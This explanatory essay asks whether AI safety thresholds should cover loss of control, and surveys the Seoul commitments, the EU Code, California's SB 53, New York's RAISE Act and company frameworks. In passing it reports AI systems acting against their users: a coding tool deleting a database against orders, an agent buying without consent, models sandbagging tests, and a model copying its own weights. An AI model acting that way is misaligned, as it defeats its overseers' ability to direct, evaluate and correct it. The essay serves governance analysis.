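# Should intolerable-risk thresholds for AI cover loss of control as well as misuse?

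## What are intolerable-risk thresholds, and what is loss of control?

An intolerable-risk threshold is a stated point beyond which a severe risk from an artificial intelligence (AI) model, unless adequately mitigated, is unacceptable. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier models, publish these thresholds in frontier safety frameworks, which are company policies on severe risks that also set out the measures each threshold triggers. The published frameworks all deal in some way with misuse, in which a person uses a model to cause harm, such as by making a biological weapon or attacking a power grid's computers. Companies, regulators and researchers disagree about whether the thresholds should also cover loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system.

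### The Seoul commitments

The word "intolerable" comes from a set of voluntary pledges that the British and South Korean governments announced when the AI Seoul Summit opened on 21 May 2024. In the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company promises to set thresholds at which severe risks from a model, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the sixteen original signatories: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI from the United States, Zhipu.ai from China, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea, Mistral AI from France and Cohere from Canada. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI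 joined in February 2025.

A signatory must explain how it chose its thresholds and give specific examples of intolerable situations. It may base a threshold on what a model can do, on estimates of risk, on the safeguards in place or on where the model will run. Whatever the basis, "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", which is harder for loss of control than for most misuse.

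The commitments don't list severe risks, so each company had to choose its own. People have disagreed about which risks to include since the commitments were announced. The UK government's announcement gave a single example of what frameworks might examine, the misuse of technology by bad actors. In the same announcement, Yi Zeng, director of the Center for Long-term AI in China, called for thresholds for "meaningful, effective and sufficient human control". Some later readings were broader than either. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), for example, lists discrimination and socioeconomic disruption alongside weapons, model autonomy and deception.

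### Thresholds for capability and thresholds for risk

A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) uses US aviation as an example to follow. There, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. A threshold for AI might limit how many percentage points a new model may add to the chance of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage.

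A capability threshold is a limit on what a model can do. The testing nonprofit METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) surveyed a version of Anthropic's policy that set one at the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and deploy a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Testers can apply this threshold without estimating a probability. They can give volunteers the model and measure the uplift, which is how much better people perform with the model than with the tools already available.

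Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds are better in principle, since harm is what people care about. But they think companies should rely mainly on capability thresholds for now, because nobody can yet estimate the risks well. There is little incident data, the worst outcomes are rare or have never happened, and researchers understand poorly why the systems fail. Knowledge is also divided between companies, which know the models, and governments, which know the likely attackers. They therefore propose that a company (or better, a regulator) first decide how much risk is acceptable, then map how a capability could lead to harm, then find the capability level at which the risk would exceed the limit, and use that level as the working threshold.

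Koessler and colleagues found that developers asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm but gave little attention to how likely the harm was. According to METR, nine of the twelve policies that companies had published by December 2025 used capability thresholds. A capability is only a rough proxy for risk, because risk also depends on how many people want to misuse a model and on the state of society's defences.

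Loss of control fits this scheme less well than misuse does. For an existing risk, such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues recommend measuring the increase that AI causes. They treat an AI system escaping human control as a new risk, which has no baseline to subtract. Uplift is also of little use as a measure, because in the central scenarios the model is not helping any person.

### Triggers and stops

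Crossing a threshold usually means that the developer must add protection, although people often talk as if it meant that work must stop. OpenAI's framework, as METR quotes it, has two levels. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, whatever the release plans. Meta's framework, in the version METR surveyed, also required Meta to stop developing a model that reached the critical level if Meta could not mitigate the risk.

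The Seoul text commits companies to mitigate risks first, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if, "in the extreme", no mitigation can keep the risk below the threshold. METR counted nine policies with conditions for halting deployment and eight with conditions for halting development. The distinction between halting deployment and halting development matters a good deal for loss of control, because a rule that applies only at release doesn't cover internal deployment, meaning a developer's use of a model inside the company, before or without public release.

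### Misuse, misalignment and loss of control

Misalignment means a model pursuing aims, or behaving in ways, that its developers did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by a large international group of experts, gives a simple example. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The agent had learned the wrong goal, but the researchers never lost control of it.

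So misalignment is only one possible cause of loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also considers people who deliberately direct a system to undermine human control, out of malice or because they believe AI should be free of restrictions. That would be both misuse and loss of control, so a framework confined to misuse might still cover some cases of loss of control.

Loss of control can also be active or passive. It is active when AI systems behave in ways that defeat oversight, and passive when people hand over so many decisions that they gradually lose control without any system working against them. The thresholds under dispute are almost entirely about active loss of control, since it is hard to see how a test of one model could detect the passive kind.

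### Does control have to be lost for good?

Authoritative definitions of loss of control differ on whether it must be permanent. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI evaluation organisation Apollo Research, compared the two definitions based on the broadest consultation, which come from the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and the International AI Safety Report. The Code refers to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which does not require permanence. The 2025 edition of the report described systems outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The 2026 edition changed this to scenarios in which regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible", which includes some cases where people regain control.

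Stix and colleagues use a 2025 incident to show how the wording of a definition affects what counts as loss of control. An AI coding tool wiped a company's production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. Read literally, the EU wording covers this incident because the user could not reliably direct the tool, while the International AI Safety Report's wording excludes it because regaining control was easy. Stix and colleagues doubt that the Code's drafters meant to include such cases, since the Code classes loss of control as a systemic risk and systemic risks must have a significant impact on the EU market. That reading of the Code seems right, but it still leaves each company to work out how serious an incident must be to count.

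Other writers have chosen definitions according to what they need the term for. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the 2026 wording because it limits emergency planning to catastrophes, and bases its scheme on the distinction between "extremely costly" and "impossible". *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) needs something observable today, so it uses a less demanding definition in which control is lost when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. A policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) thought the term covered a "very wide spectrum", and in its loosest usage it includes even a chatbot that gets around one of its own guardrails.

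*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) finds that neither the EU Code nor SB 53, the 2025 California law that makes large developers publish their frameworks, defines loss of control completely enough for consistent oversight. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues that the problem is more basic, because hardly anyone defines control itself. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Under this definition, control comes in degrees, one group can have it while another has lost it, and even ordinary AI systems can erode it. This is a more convincing account than most of what people stand to lose, but it would make a poor threshold because a tester would have to measure how well people are achieving their own goals, which no evaluation of a model can do.

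### Apollo's three degrees

To address confusion about what "loss of control" means, Stix and colleagues classify it by severity (how many people an event harms, and how badly) and persistence (how hard the event is to interrupt).

- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to contain. The deleted database belongs here. So does a case in which OpenAI's Operator agent, told only to find the cheapest option, made a purchase without the user's consent.
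- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is difficult to contain, though people can do it at a price. In one published scenario, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, hospitals and ports slow to a crawl, and the system resists removal while people pull machines offline. Recovery is slow, but it comes.
- **Strict loss of control** is maximally severe and permanent. The example is human extinction.

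They draw the line between the first two degrees at roughly $1.4 billion of economic damage, an inflation-adjusted figure from a 2011 US government risk assessment, and do not count anything below it as loss of control. To support this, they reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of which were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage. Eight of these were bounded, four were strict, and none were deviations.

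The vocabulary is useful, but the evidence for the boundary is thin. The reviewers searched for works about the implications of future AI progress and kept only scenarios whose outcome they could price, so it is not surprising that they found few small cases. They also used the same dollar estimate for severity and persistence, so no scenario could score high on one and low on the other. But a copy of a model could run on rented servers, do very little damage and survive every attempt to shut it down. People would have lost control of it in the ordinary sense of the words, even though the cost was trivial, and a threshold of $1.4 billion in damage would be reached too late.

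### Why proposals name precursors

A threshold has to trigger a response before the harm occurs, and after a loss of control there may be no chance to respond. Proposals therefore name capabilities that a system would probably need to get out of control and that evaluators can test for in advance. Four of these capabilities recur across the proposals.

Model autonomy is a model's ability to carry out long tasks without human direction. A model that loses track of its task after ten steps cannot sustain an effort to undermine its overseers. Self-replication is a model's ability to copy itself and keep the copies running without human help, so that shutting down one copy does not stop the others. Automated AI research, in which models improve their successors, could produce new models faster than people can check them. It also gives models access to the developer's own systems, where the work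 takes place.

Evaluation deception occurs when a model misleads its testers about its capabilities or safety. The term describes the model's outputs and their effects, and doesn't imply that the model is conscious. Evaluation awareness, the ability to tell a test from real use, makes such deception easier. In some experiments covered by the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models scored lower than usual on capability tests after researchers told them that high scores would bring restrictions. A model that does this on a biological weapons test can be wrongly judged to fall below a misuse threshold, so even a developer concerned only with misuse has a reason to track evaluation deception. Raman and colleagues accordingly class it as a cross-cutting risk.

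None of these capabilities amounts to loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three conditions that would all have to hold for that: the system has sufficient capabilities, it has a propensity to use them against human control, and people deploy it somewhere that gives it access and opportunity. In one laboratory study, a model copied what it had been told were its own code and weights to new servers. This showed part of the first condition, in an experiment that people were running. A customer service chatbot built on the same model, with no access to cloud computing, would have far less opportunity to do anything similar.

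Experts also don't agree on which capabilities matter. Stix and colleagues found no consensus on which ones are necessary, what they consist of, or how much of each is dangerous. The official lists differ too; the *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes persuasion, for instance. Setting a precursor threshold in effect assumes a particular route to loss of control. That assumption may be reasonable, but a model could cross the threshold and remain entirely under control, or lead to loss of control by a route that nobody had listed.

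One such route requires no misalignment. Stix and colleagues call it a "pure malfunction" and argue that it could still occur after researchers had solved alignment, which is one reason their practical advice concerns the access and permissions that people give AI systems. Suppose a faulty software update causes an AI system that runs part of a power grid to lock out its operators. The operators have lost control even though the system did not scheme against them, and a test for deception would not have detected the fault. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* notes that most existing frameworks concentrate on misalignment.

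## Which proposals stop at misuse, and which go further?

Most public proposals since 2024 go beyond misuse. Those that stop at misuse are mainly company frameworks. In 2024, guidance on the misuse of frontier models from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology also stopped there, as did the first draft of the recommendations by Raman and colleagues at UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity.

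The wider scope goes back to two international statements from the first half of 2024. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from a Beijing meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), sets out five limits on AI systems proposed by scientists from China and Western countries. Two months later, in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), government ministers agreed to work on shared thresholds.

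More formal rules followed in 2025. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is the part of the EU Code of Practice that deals with severe risks. California passed its frontier AI law, *California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025). New York then aligned its RAISE Act with California's law, as the law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Outside government, the Global Call for AI Red Lines campaign began in September 2025. The Future Society, a nonprofit and one of the campaign's founders, later published a fuller list of unacceptable risks in *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026).

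| Proposal and date | Author | Risks listed | Wording on loss of control | Does it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing red lines, March 2024 | Scientists at the IDAIS meeting | Self-replication or self-improvement, power seeking, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, deception | No system should copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance" | No |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Chemical and biological weapons, evasion of human oversight | "capability or propensity to evade human oversight" | No |
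| Berkeley draft, November 2024 | Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity | Malicious use | Nothing outside malicious use, by the final paper's account | No |
| Berkeley final paper, February 2025 | Raman and colleagues | Weapons, cyberattacks, model autonomy, persuasion, deception, toxicity, discrimination, socioeconomic disruption | "loss of human oversight", as a gloss on model autonomy | No |
| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | Independent experts, for the European Commission | Weapons, loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation | People losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act behind it is binding |
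| Global Call for AI Red Lines, September 2025 | The Future Society and partners | Asks governments to draw the lines | A section on loss of control in the 2026 follow-up report | No |
| SB 53, September 2025 | State of California | Help with weapons, cyberattacks and serious crimes without human oversight, evasion of control | "Evading the control of its frontier developer or user" | Yes |
| RAISE Act, amended 2026 | State of New York | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Yes, from 1 January 2027 |

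### The two statements of 2024

Ministers met in Seoul on 22 May 2024, the day after the companies made their commitments. The Seoul Ministerial Statement gives equal weight to two ways a model could pose a severe risk. The model could meaningfully help non-state actors to develop, produce, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons, or it could evade human oversight, whether by getting round safeguards, by manipulation and deception, or by replicating and adapting without explicit human approval. The statement's account of severe risks doesn't mention cyberattacks, or nuclear and radiological weapons.

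The ministers wrote only of a model's capability when discussing weapons, but of its "capability or propensity" when discussing oversight. Propensity means what a model tends to do. A terrorist who misuses a model supplies the motive, so the model needs only the ability. In most loss-of-control scenarios nobody is directing the model to escape, so its own tendencies matter too. That also makes the risk harder to test for, and the ministers were more tentative about it. The paragraph on oversight notes the importance of gathering more empirical data on highly agentic models, meaning those that plan and act for themselves over many steps, while the paragraph on weapons has no such caveat.

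The UK government's press release *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* goes beyond misuse to include evasion of oversight, but its opening summary gives only biological and chemical weapons as examples.

The Seoul statement commits governments to very little. Ministers planned to identify thresholds with companies, researchers and civil society, and had the "ambition" of developing proposals before the next summit, in France in February 2025. Raman and colleagues note that The Future Society and its partners were still calling for concrete thresholds in January 2025. China attended the ministerial meetings but did not join the agreement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024).

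Some prominent Chinese scientists had already endorsed a similar scope. Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI 'Red Lines'* lists the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao among the signatories of the Beijing statement of 10–11 March 2024, along with Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

Only one of the five Beijing red lines, the one on weapons, is about helping people do harm. The cyberattack line applies to systems that can carry out damaging attacks autonomously, so a model that coached a human hacker would not cross it. The replication line covers both exact copies and the creation of new AI systems of similar or greater ability, so it includes automated AI research that no person has approved. The deception line comes close to describing evasion of oversight, though not in those words. It forbids what amounts to evaluation deception, where a system can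 consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could, or would, cross the other four lines.

The IDAIS signatories also wanted governments to enforce the lines by registering large models and training runs and denying market access to systems that breach them. Developers would have to demonstrate that a system will not cross a line. None of this has legal force. The wording is also stricter than the evidence could support, since showing that a system cannot copy itself without help is much harder than showing that it failed to do so in a test.

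### What changed in the Berkeley recommendations

The Berkeley paper appeared as a draft in November 2024 and in final form in February 2025. The reason it gives for widening its scope has little to do with model autonomy or deception. But because the final version includes both, the paper can look like a case of experts starting with misuse and then adding loss of control.

They say their draft defined "capability-based categories for intolerable malicious use risks" and left out other unacceptable uses and impacts. They held a roundtable on 12 November and then an online workshop on 16 December, whose feedback greatly influenced the revision. They also cite the second draft of the EU Code, which came out three days after the workshop. Concerns about societal harm persuaded them. They came to think the most likely serious damage would build up gradually as AI spreads through important areas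 of life, for example from unmanaged job losses or large-scale algorithmic discrimination. They also worried that thresholds for specialised and sometimes futuristic capabilities would draw attention away from the harms of existing systems.

That is why the final list includes discrimination, socioeconomic disruption and toxicity, which covers hate speech and child sexual abuse material. The Berkeley paper can therefore be cited both by people who want thresholds for loss of control and by people who think the debate about catastrophic capabilities is too narrow.

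Autonomy and deception may not have been new in February. The paper doesn't name any of the draft's individual categories when it describes the revision. It describes the main change in scope as a move beyond capability-based risks, but autonomy and deception are capabilities. Elsewhere, the paper describes the focus of the Google, OpenAI and Anthropic frameworks as misuse, even though those frameworks already covered autonomous capabilities. If the November draft used the word in the same way, its list headed "malicious use" could already have included autonomy. The revision is therefore weak evidence that expert opinion moved from misuse to loss of control.

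The two relevant categories in the final paper, autonomy and deception, also mix loss of control with other risks. Raman and colleagues' autonomy category includes weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, which armed forces might deploy deliberately. Their example of deception is a model that hides its knowledge of weapons from testers and later helps a terrorist, so the eventual harm is misuse.

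The paper's recommendations are not binding, but it argues that regulators should establish the acceptable levels of harm rather than leave companies to set the limits alone. It cites a survey in which between 51% and 78% of AI experts agreed that third parties should set thresholds.

### The EU Code requires a tier for loss of control

The EU Code comes closest to making a loss-of-control threshold compulsory. It has four "specified" systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies that sign must always assess all four. They must also work out for themselves which other systemic risks their models pose, such as threats to fundamental rights.

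The difference between the specified risks and the rest matters when a company decides how much risk to accept. It normally does this by defining tiers, which are levels of risk expressed in terms of what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie above anything the model has reached. If tiers are unsuitable for a risk that the company has identified itself, it may use another criterion. The European Commission's text does not allow this for the four specified risks, which include loss of control. A signatory therefore has to define a measurable tier for loss of control, and can't give a general assurance instead by arguing that the risk is too poorly understood.

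The Code also requires that a signatory proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if it has found the risks acceptable, with a safety margin for weak tests and for safeguards that might fail. Because this rule covers development and use as well as sale, it applies to models that a company runs only internally, provided they fall under the Code.

The Code lists these possible sources of loss of control: misalignment, self-replication, self-improvement, deception, resistance to changes in the model's goals, power seeking, the autonomous creation of other AI systems, and "self-reasoning", which an appendix explains partly as the ability to know when a test is under way. The list covers the usual precursors, but the Code doesn't specify how much of any of them is unacceptable, so two companies could both comply with tiers set at very different levels.

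The chairs of the drafting groups call the Code a voluntary tool for meeting obligations in the EU's AI Act, but the obligations themselves are mandatory, so a company that declines to sign must satisfy the Act in some other way. The chairs wrote the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under these obligations. They warned that the Act's threshold of 10^25 computing operations could soon cover hundreds of models.

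METR's example framework for developers to copy uses the same four headings as the Code, with loss of control listed between CBRN weapons and harmful manipulation.

### Evading control in American state law

SB 53 lets developers choose their own capability thresholds rather than setting a limit itself. It applies most fully to large frontier developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must publish and follow a framework with thresholds for capabilities that could pose a "catastrophic risk", as defined in the law.

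The definition has two parts. First, the harm has to be very large: death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Second, the model has to do one of the following:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
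- evade the control of its developer or user.

Only the item on weapons in the Californian definition is plainly about misuse. If a criminal directed a model step by step through an attack on a hospital's computers, the attack would probably fall outside the item on cyberattacks, because a person was supervising the model. The definition's wording therefore focuses more on models acting without human supervision than on misuse. The legislature's findings are more balanced. They refer to catastrophic risks from both malicious uses and malfunctions, and loss of control is one of the examples.

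SB 53 also requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days. Two of the four kinds of incident it defines bear directly on loss of control. The first is loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury, and a single injury is enough. The second is a model using deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, but this counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

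The deception clause is the closest the law comes to limiting a precursor, because it can apply before anyone has been hurt. But it triggers only a report and does not oblige the developer to stop using the model. The developer would also have to notice the deception and make the first judgement about whether catastrophic risk has materially increased.

SB 53 also requires a large developer's framework to cover risks from the developer's internal use of its models, including the risk of a model circumventing oversight mechanisms. The developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of internal use, by default every three months. A framework that requires checks only before public release would not satisfy these duties.

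New York's RAISE Act has nearly the same scope as California's law. Amendments gave it the same thresholds for revenue and computing power, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Its definition of catastrophic risk, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), includes evading the control of a developer or user. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) shows that the act also contains the clause on deceptive models. The main difference for loss of control is that developers in New York will have to report incidents sooner, within 72 hours. New York's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

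Illinois has now also passed a frontier AI law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the other two as a law about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, which fairly describes the American approach generally. These states require companies to disclose how they handle a risk, while the EU Code requires its signatories to decide whether the risk is acceptable before they proceed.

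### Red lines since 2025

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched ahead of the UN General Assembly in September 2025, is more ambitious about enforcement but vaguer about what the red lines should be. It asks governments to agree on enforceable limits and leaves them to decide most of the details. The Future Society's later report gives a better idea of what the Call's organisers have in mind. It covers loss of control alongside cyberattacks and CBRN threats, with further sections on autonomous control of critical infrastructure, lethal autonomous weapons and human rights. The Call itself shouldn't be counted as a loss-of-control threshold, because it asks governments to set limits but doesn't set one.

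Chinese institutions have also identified risks beyond misuse. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), whose contributors include staff of Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, defines catastrophic and existential risks mainly in terms of loss of control, deception, self-replication and the spread of dangerous capabilities. In September 2026, TC260, China's main standards body for cybersecurity and AI, identified disobedience and deception by models as risks, according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, a survey by MIRI, an American nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI.

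The World Internet Conference report treats misuse and crime, false information, and failures in critical systems as the more pressing risks because they already do real damage. According to the report, the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe remain poorly understood. It nonetheless recommends that developers set capability thresholds in advance wherever the consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse. So a person can believe that misuse is the bigger problem today and still want a limit for loss of control. The report is a scholarly assessment, with a disclaimer that it does not represent the position of any country or institution.

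The agreement among these proposals is some evidence that they are right, but less than their number suggests, because they aren't independent. Stuart Russell signed the Beijing statement and also took part in the Berkeley workshops. Yi Zeng, who called for thresholds on human control at the time of the Seoul summit, co-leads the programme behind the World Internet Conference report. The Berkeley authors cite a draft of the EU Code, and New York amended its law to match California's. A fairly small group of people has been persuading a growing number of institutions, and while they may well be right, the number of proposals doesn't prove it.

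### How far company frameworks differ

The risks a company chooses to include in its framework have practical effects that a public statement may not have. Tech Policy Press' *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* describes intolerable-risk thresholds as one of the few ways companies may be willing to refuse a release.

Companies have a reason to keep the list of risks in their frontier frameworks short. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own safety body, explains in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) that many developers already have broad policies for ordinary risks. Frontier frameworks add scrutiny for the most severe, large-scale risks, which conventional risk management may not handle well. This is a reasonable case for leaving out offensive language, for example, but not loss of control, which would be among the most severe outcomes if it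 happened. A company that omits loss of control needs another argument, such as that it is too unlikely or too hard to measure.

The early frameworks covered precursors to loss of control. Raman and colleagues compared the policies that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had published by late 2024 and found that these policies covered autonomous capabilities as well as CBRN weapons and cyberattacks. Some also considered persuasion and, to a lesser extent, deception. The range of risks covered widened as more companies published frameworks to meet their Seoul commitments.

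At the end of 2025, Google DeepMind's framework was one of the broadest. It covered misuse, automated AI research, and misalignment, including the possibility that a model might interfere with people's ability to direct it or shut it down. The South Korean company Naver and Elon Musk's xAI treated loss of control as a main category of risk alongside misuse.

Several other companies had thresholds for one or two precursors to loss of control but none for loss of control itself. Anthropic and Amazon had thresholds for automated AI research. Microsoft had one for advanced autonomy, and the coding company Magic had one for autonomous replication. OpenAI set thresholds for self-improvement and put replication and undermining safeguards in a separate group of capabilities it was still studying.

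Whether these companies cover loss of control depends on how one counts a threshold for automated AI research. A framework with this threshold but nothing on deception or resistance to oversight should get credit for covering only one route to loss of control, because a model could be a mediocre researcher, stay well below the threshold, and still deceive its testers.

Some company frameworks went beyond misuse to include harms other than loss of control. Nvidia listed large-scale discrimination, and Cohere, which sells models to businesses, included harms that arise when customers use a model in ordinary ways. Whether a company's framework goes beyond misuse is therefore a separate question from whether it covers loss of control, as was also the case in the Berkeley paper.

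Two of the Seoul signatories limited their thresholds to misuse in 2025. Meta's covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons until the company added loss of control in 2026. G42, a technology group from the United Arab Emirates, published a framework in February 2025 with thresholds for biological threats and offensive cyber operations. At least in that version, it is the clearest remaining misuse-only framework from a Seoul signatory.

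A large developer covered by SB 53 would now have trouble defending a framework with thresholds only for weapons and hacking, because it would leave two duties unmet. The framework must address capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, which by definition includes a model evading control, and it must explain how the company manages models that circumvent oversight during internal use. The developer could still set its loss-of-control threshold very high or describe it in general terms.

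## Is loss of control too speculative to set a limit for?

The best argument for leaving loss of control out of a framework is that if nobody knows how it would happen or how likely it is, any limit looks arbitrary. A framework with arbitrary limits may be worse than a shorter one that people can apply. Several serious researchers have made arguments that support this view, although most weren't writing about thresholds and two have since revised their positions.

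### The industry's own tests

The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) lists four features of the risks for which these frameworks are especially valuable:

- The model adds to the risk, and isn't merely about as useful to an attacker as existing tools such as search engines.
- The harm could be severe and large in scale, with many people hurt or tens of billions of dollars of damage.
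- There is a credible pathway to extreme harm.
- The harm could be instantaneous, or irreversible once it has begun.

Loss of control passes two of these fairly easily. The Forum gives "introducing entirely new risk categories" as an example of added risk, and the scenarios that worry people would cause far more than tens of billions of dollars in damage. Some definitions of loss of control also include irreversibility. It is less clear that loss of control would happen quickly, since some researchers expect plenty of warning.

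Most of the dispute is about credibility. The Forum says an unlikely risk can still be credible, and that the potential for catastrophe can justify including a low-probability scenario. But it also says developers have limited evidence about how harm would occur and must avoid "becoming overly speculative".

The Forum says consensus is emerging on three domains: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and "advanced autonomous behavior", which means models pursuing objectives that conflict with human intentions or rapidly improving themselves. In the same passage, it calls the risks from autonomous behavior entirely novel and says they "lack established assessment frameworks". People can agree that a risk belongs on the list before they know how to test for it, but a company that wants to leave out loss of control can quote the passage in its defence. The company would not be out of line with the Forum's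 members either, since the Forum says only that every member's framework covers at least two of the three domains.

### Nobody agrees on how it would happen

An analyst who studies biological weapons can list the steps an attacker would have to take, such as choosing, obtaining, growing and releasing a pathogen, and then ask where a model would help. The Forum treats this kind of mapping as central to deciding what a framework should cover. Researchers have mapped loss of control in many competing ways. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, reviewed the literature and found some researchers worried about a powerful system suddenly breaking out of a laboratory, others about humanity gradually losing power as people come to depend on AI, and others about losing control of the systems in use today.

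The lack of agreement makes it harder for companies to set thresholds. The procedure that Koessler and colleagues recommend requires an account of how a capability could lead to harm. Without one, it is hard to say which capability to limit, and harder still to say at what level. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also describes the likelihood, nature and timing of the risk as "unusually ambiguous", as quoted in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, an Associated Press story (Veiga, 2026).

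But the Forum's test requires only that a pathway be credible, not that researchers agree on it. Researchers who disagree about which of several pathways is most likely haven't ruled them all out. If two or three are plausible, the overall risk is higher than if only one were. At least one does have to be convincing by itself, though, because a long list of weak scenarios doesn't add up to a strong case.

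Safety engineers also have ways of tracing pathways to an accident before one has happened. Barrett and colleagues adapt System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which practitioners in safety-critical industries have used for decades. The analyst first lists the losses to be prevented and the hazards, which are the states of the system that could lead to those losses. The analyst then draws the system as a control loop, in which a controller issues commands, actuators carry them out, and sensors report what happened. Finally, the analyst looks for commands that would be unsafe and works back to their possible causes, such as a late sensor reading or a controller's inaccurate model of the process. In this scheme, an accident can happen even when every component works as designed.

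The essay *Engineering a Safer World* draws on the same tradition and treats loss of control more as a process, or even a vicious cycle, than as one decisive moment. If that is right, people could agree on a limit for the early stages even if they disagree about how the process would end.

STPA doesn't settle the matter, though. Barrett and colleagues studied a simple loop, and they say their work does not yet fully address systems that have many AI agents or that improve themselves. They don't try to deal with alignment, and they call it an open question whether the framework can be applied to AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. These cases most worry the people who want a threshold. Analysts can use STPA to trace how control might fail in a particular deployment, such as their example of an intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats, but they can't yet use it to trace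 a route from a new frontier model to a catastrophe. That is a good reason to doubt any particular choice of capability for the threshold, but a much weaker reason to leave out loss of control.

### There is no base rate

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Princeton researchers Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in detail against basing policy on estimates of existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparable). They ask how a forecaster could justify such an estimate to a sceptic.

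One way to estimate a risk is to count past cases. An insurer can estimate a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers. There are no similar cases for extinction caused by AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor dismiss the substitutes that people have tried, such as animal extinctions and the industrial revolution. We can't infer from any of them whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it.

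Another way is to reason from a theory. This works for asteroids because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Physicists can also calculate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and governance.

That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which AI experts and skilled general forecasters tried to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their estimates ran from 0.25% to 12%. The general forecasters' median was 0.38%. Veiga reports that there is still no consensus on how likely any of the scenarios is, and that an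 Anthropic researcher who resigned in September 2026 put the chance of extinction within a decade at 10%.

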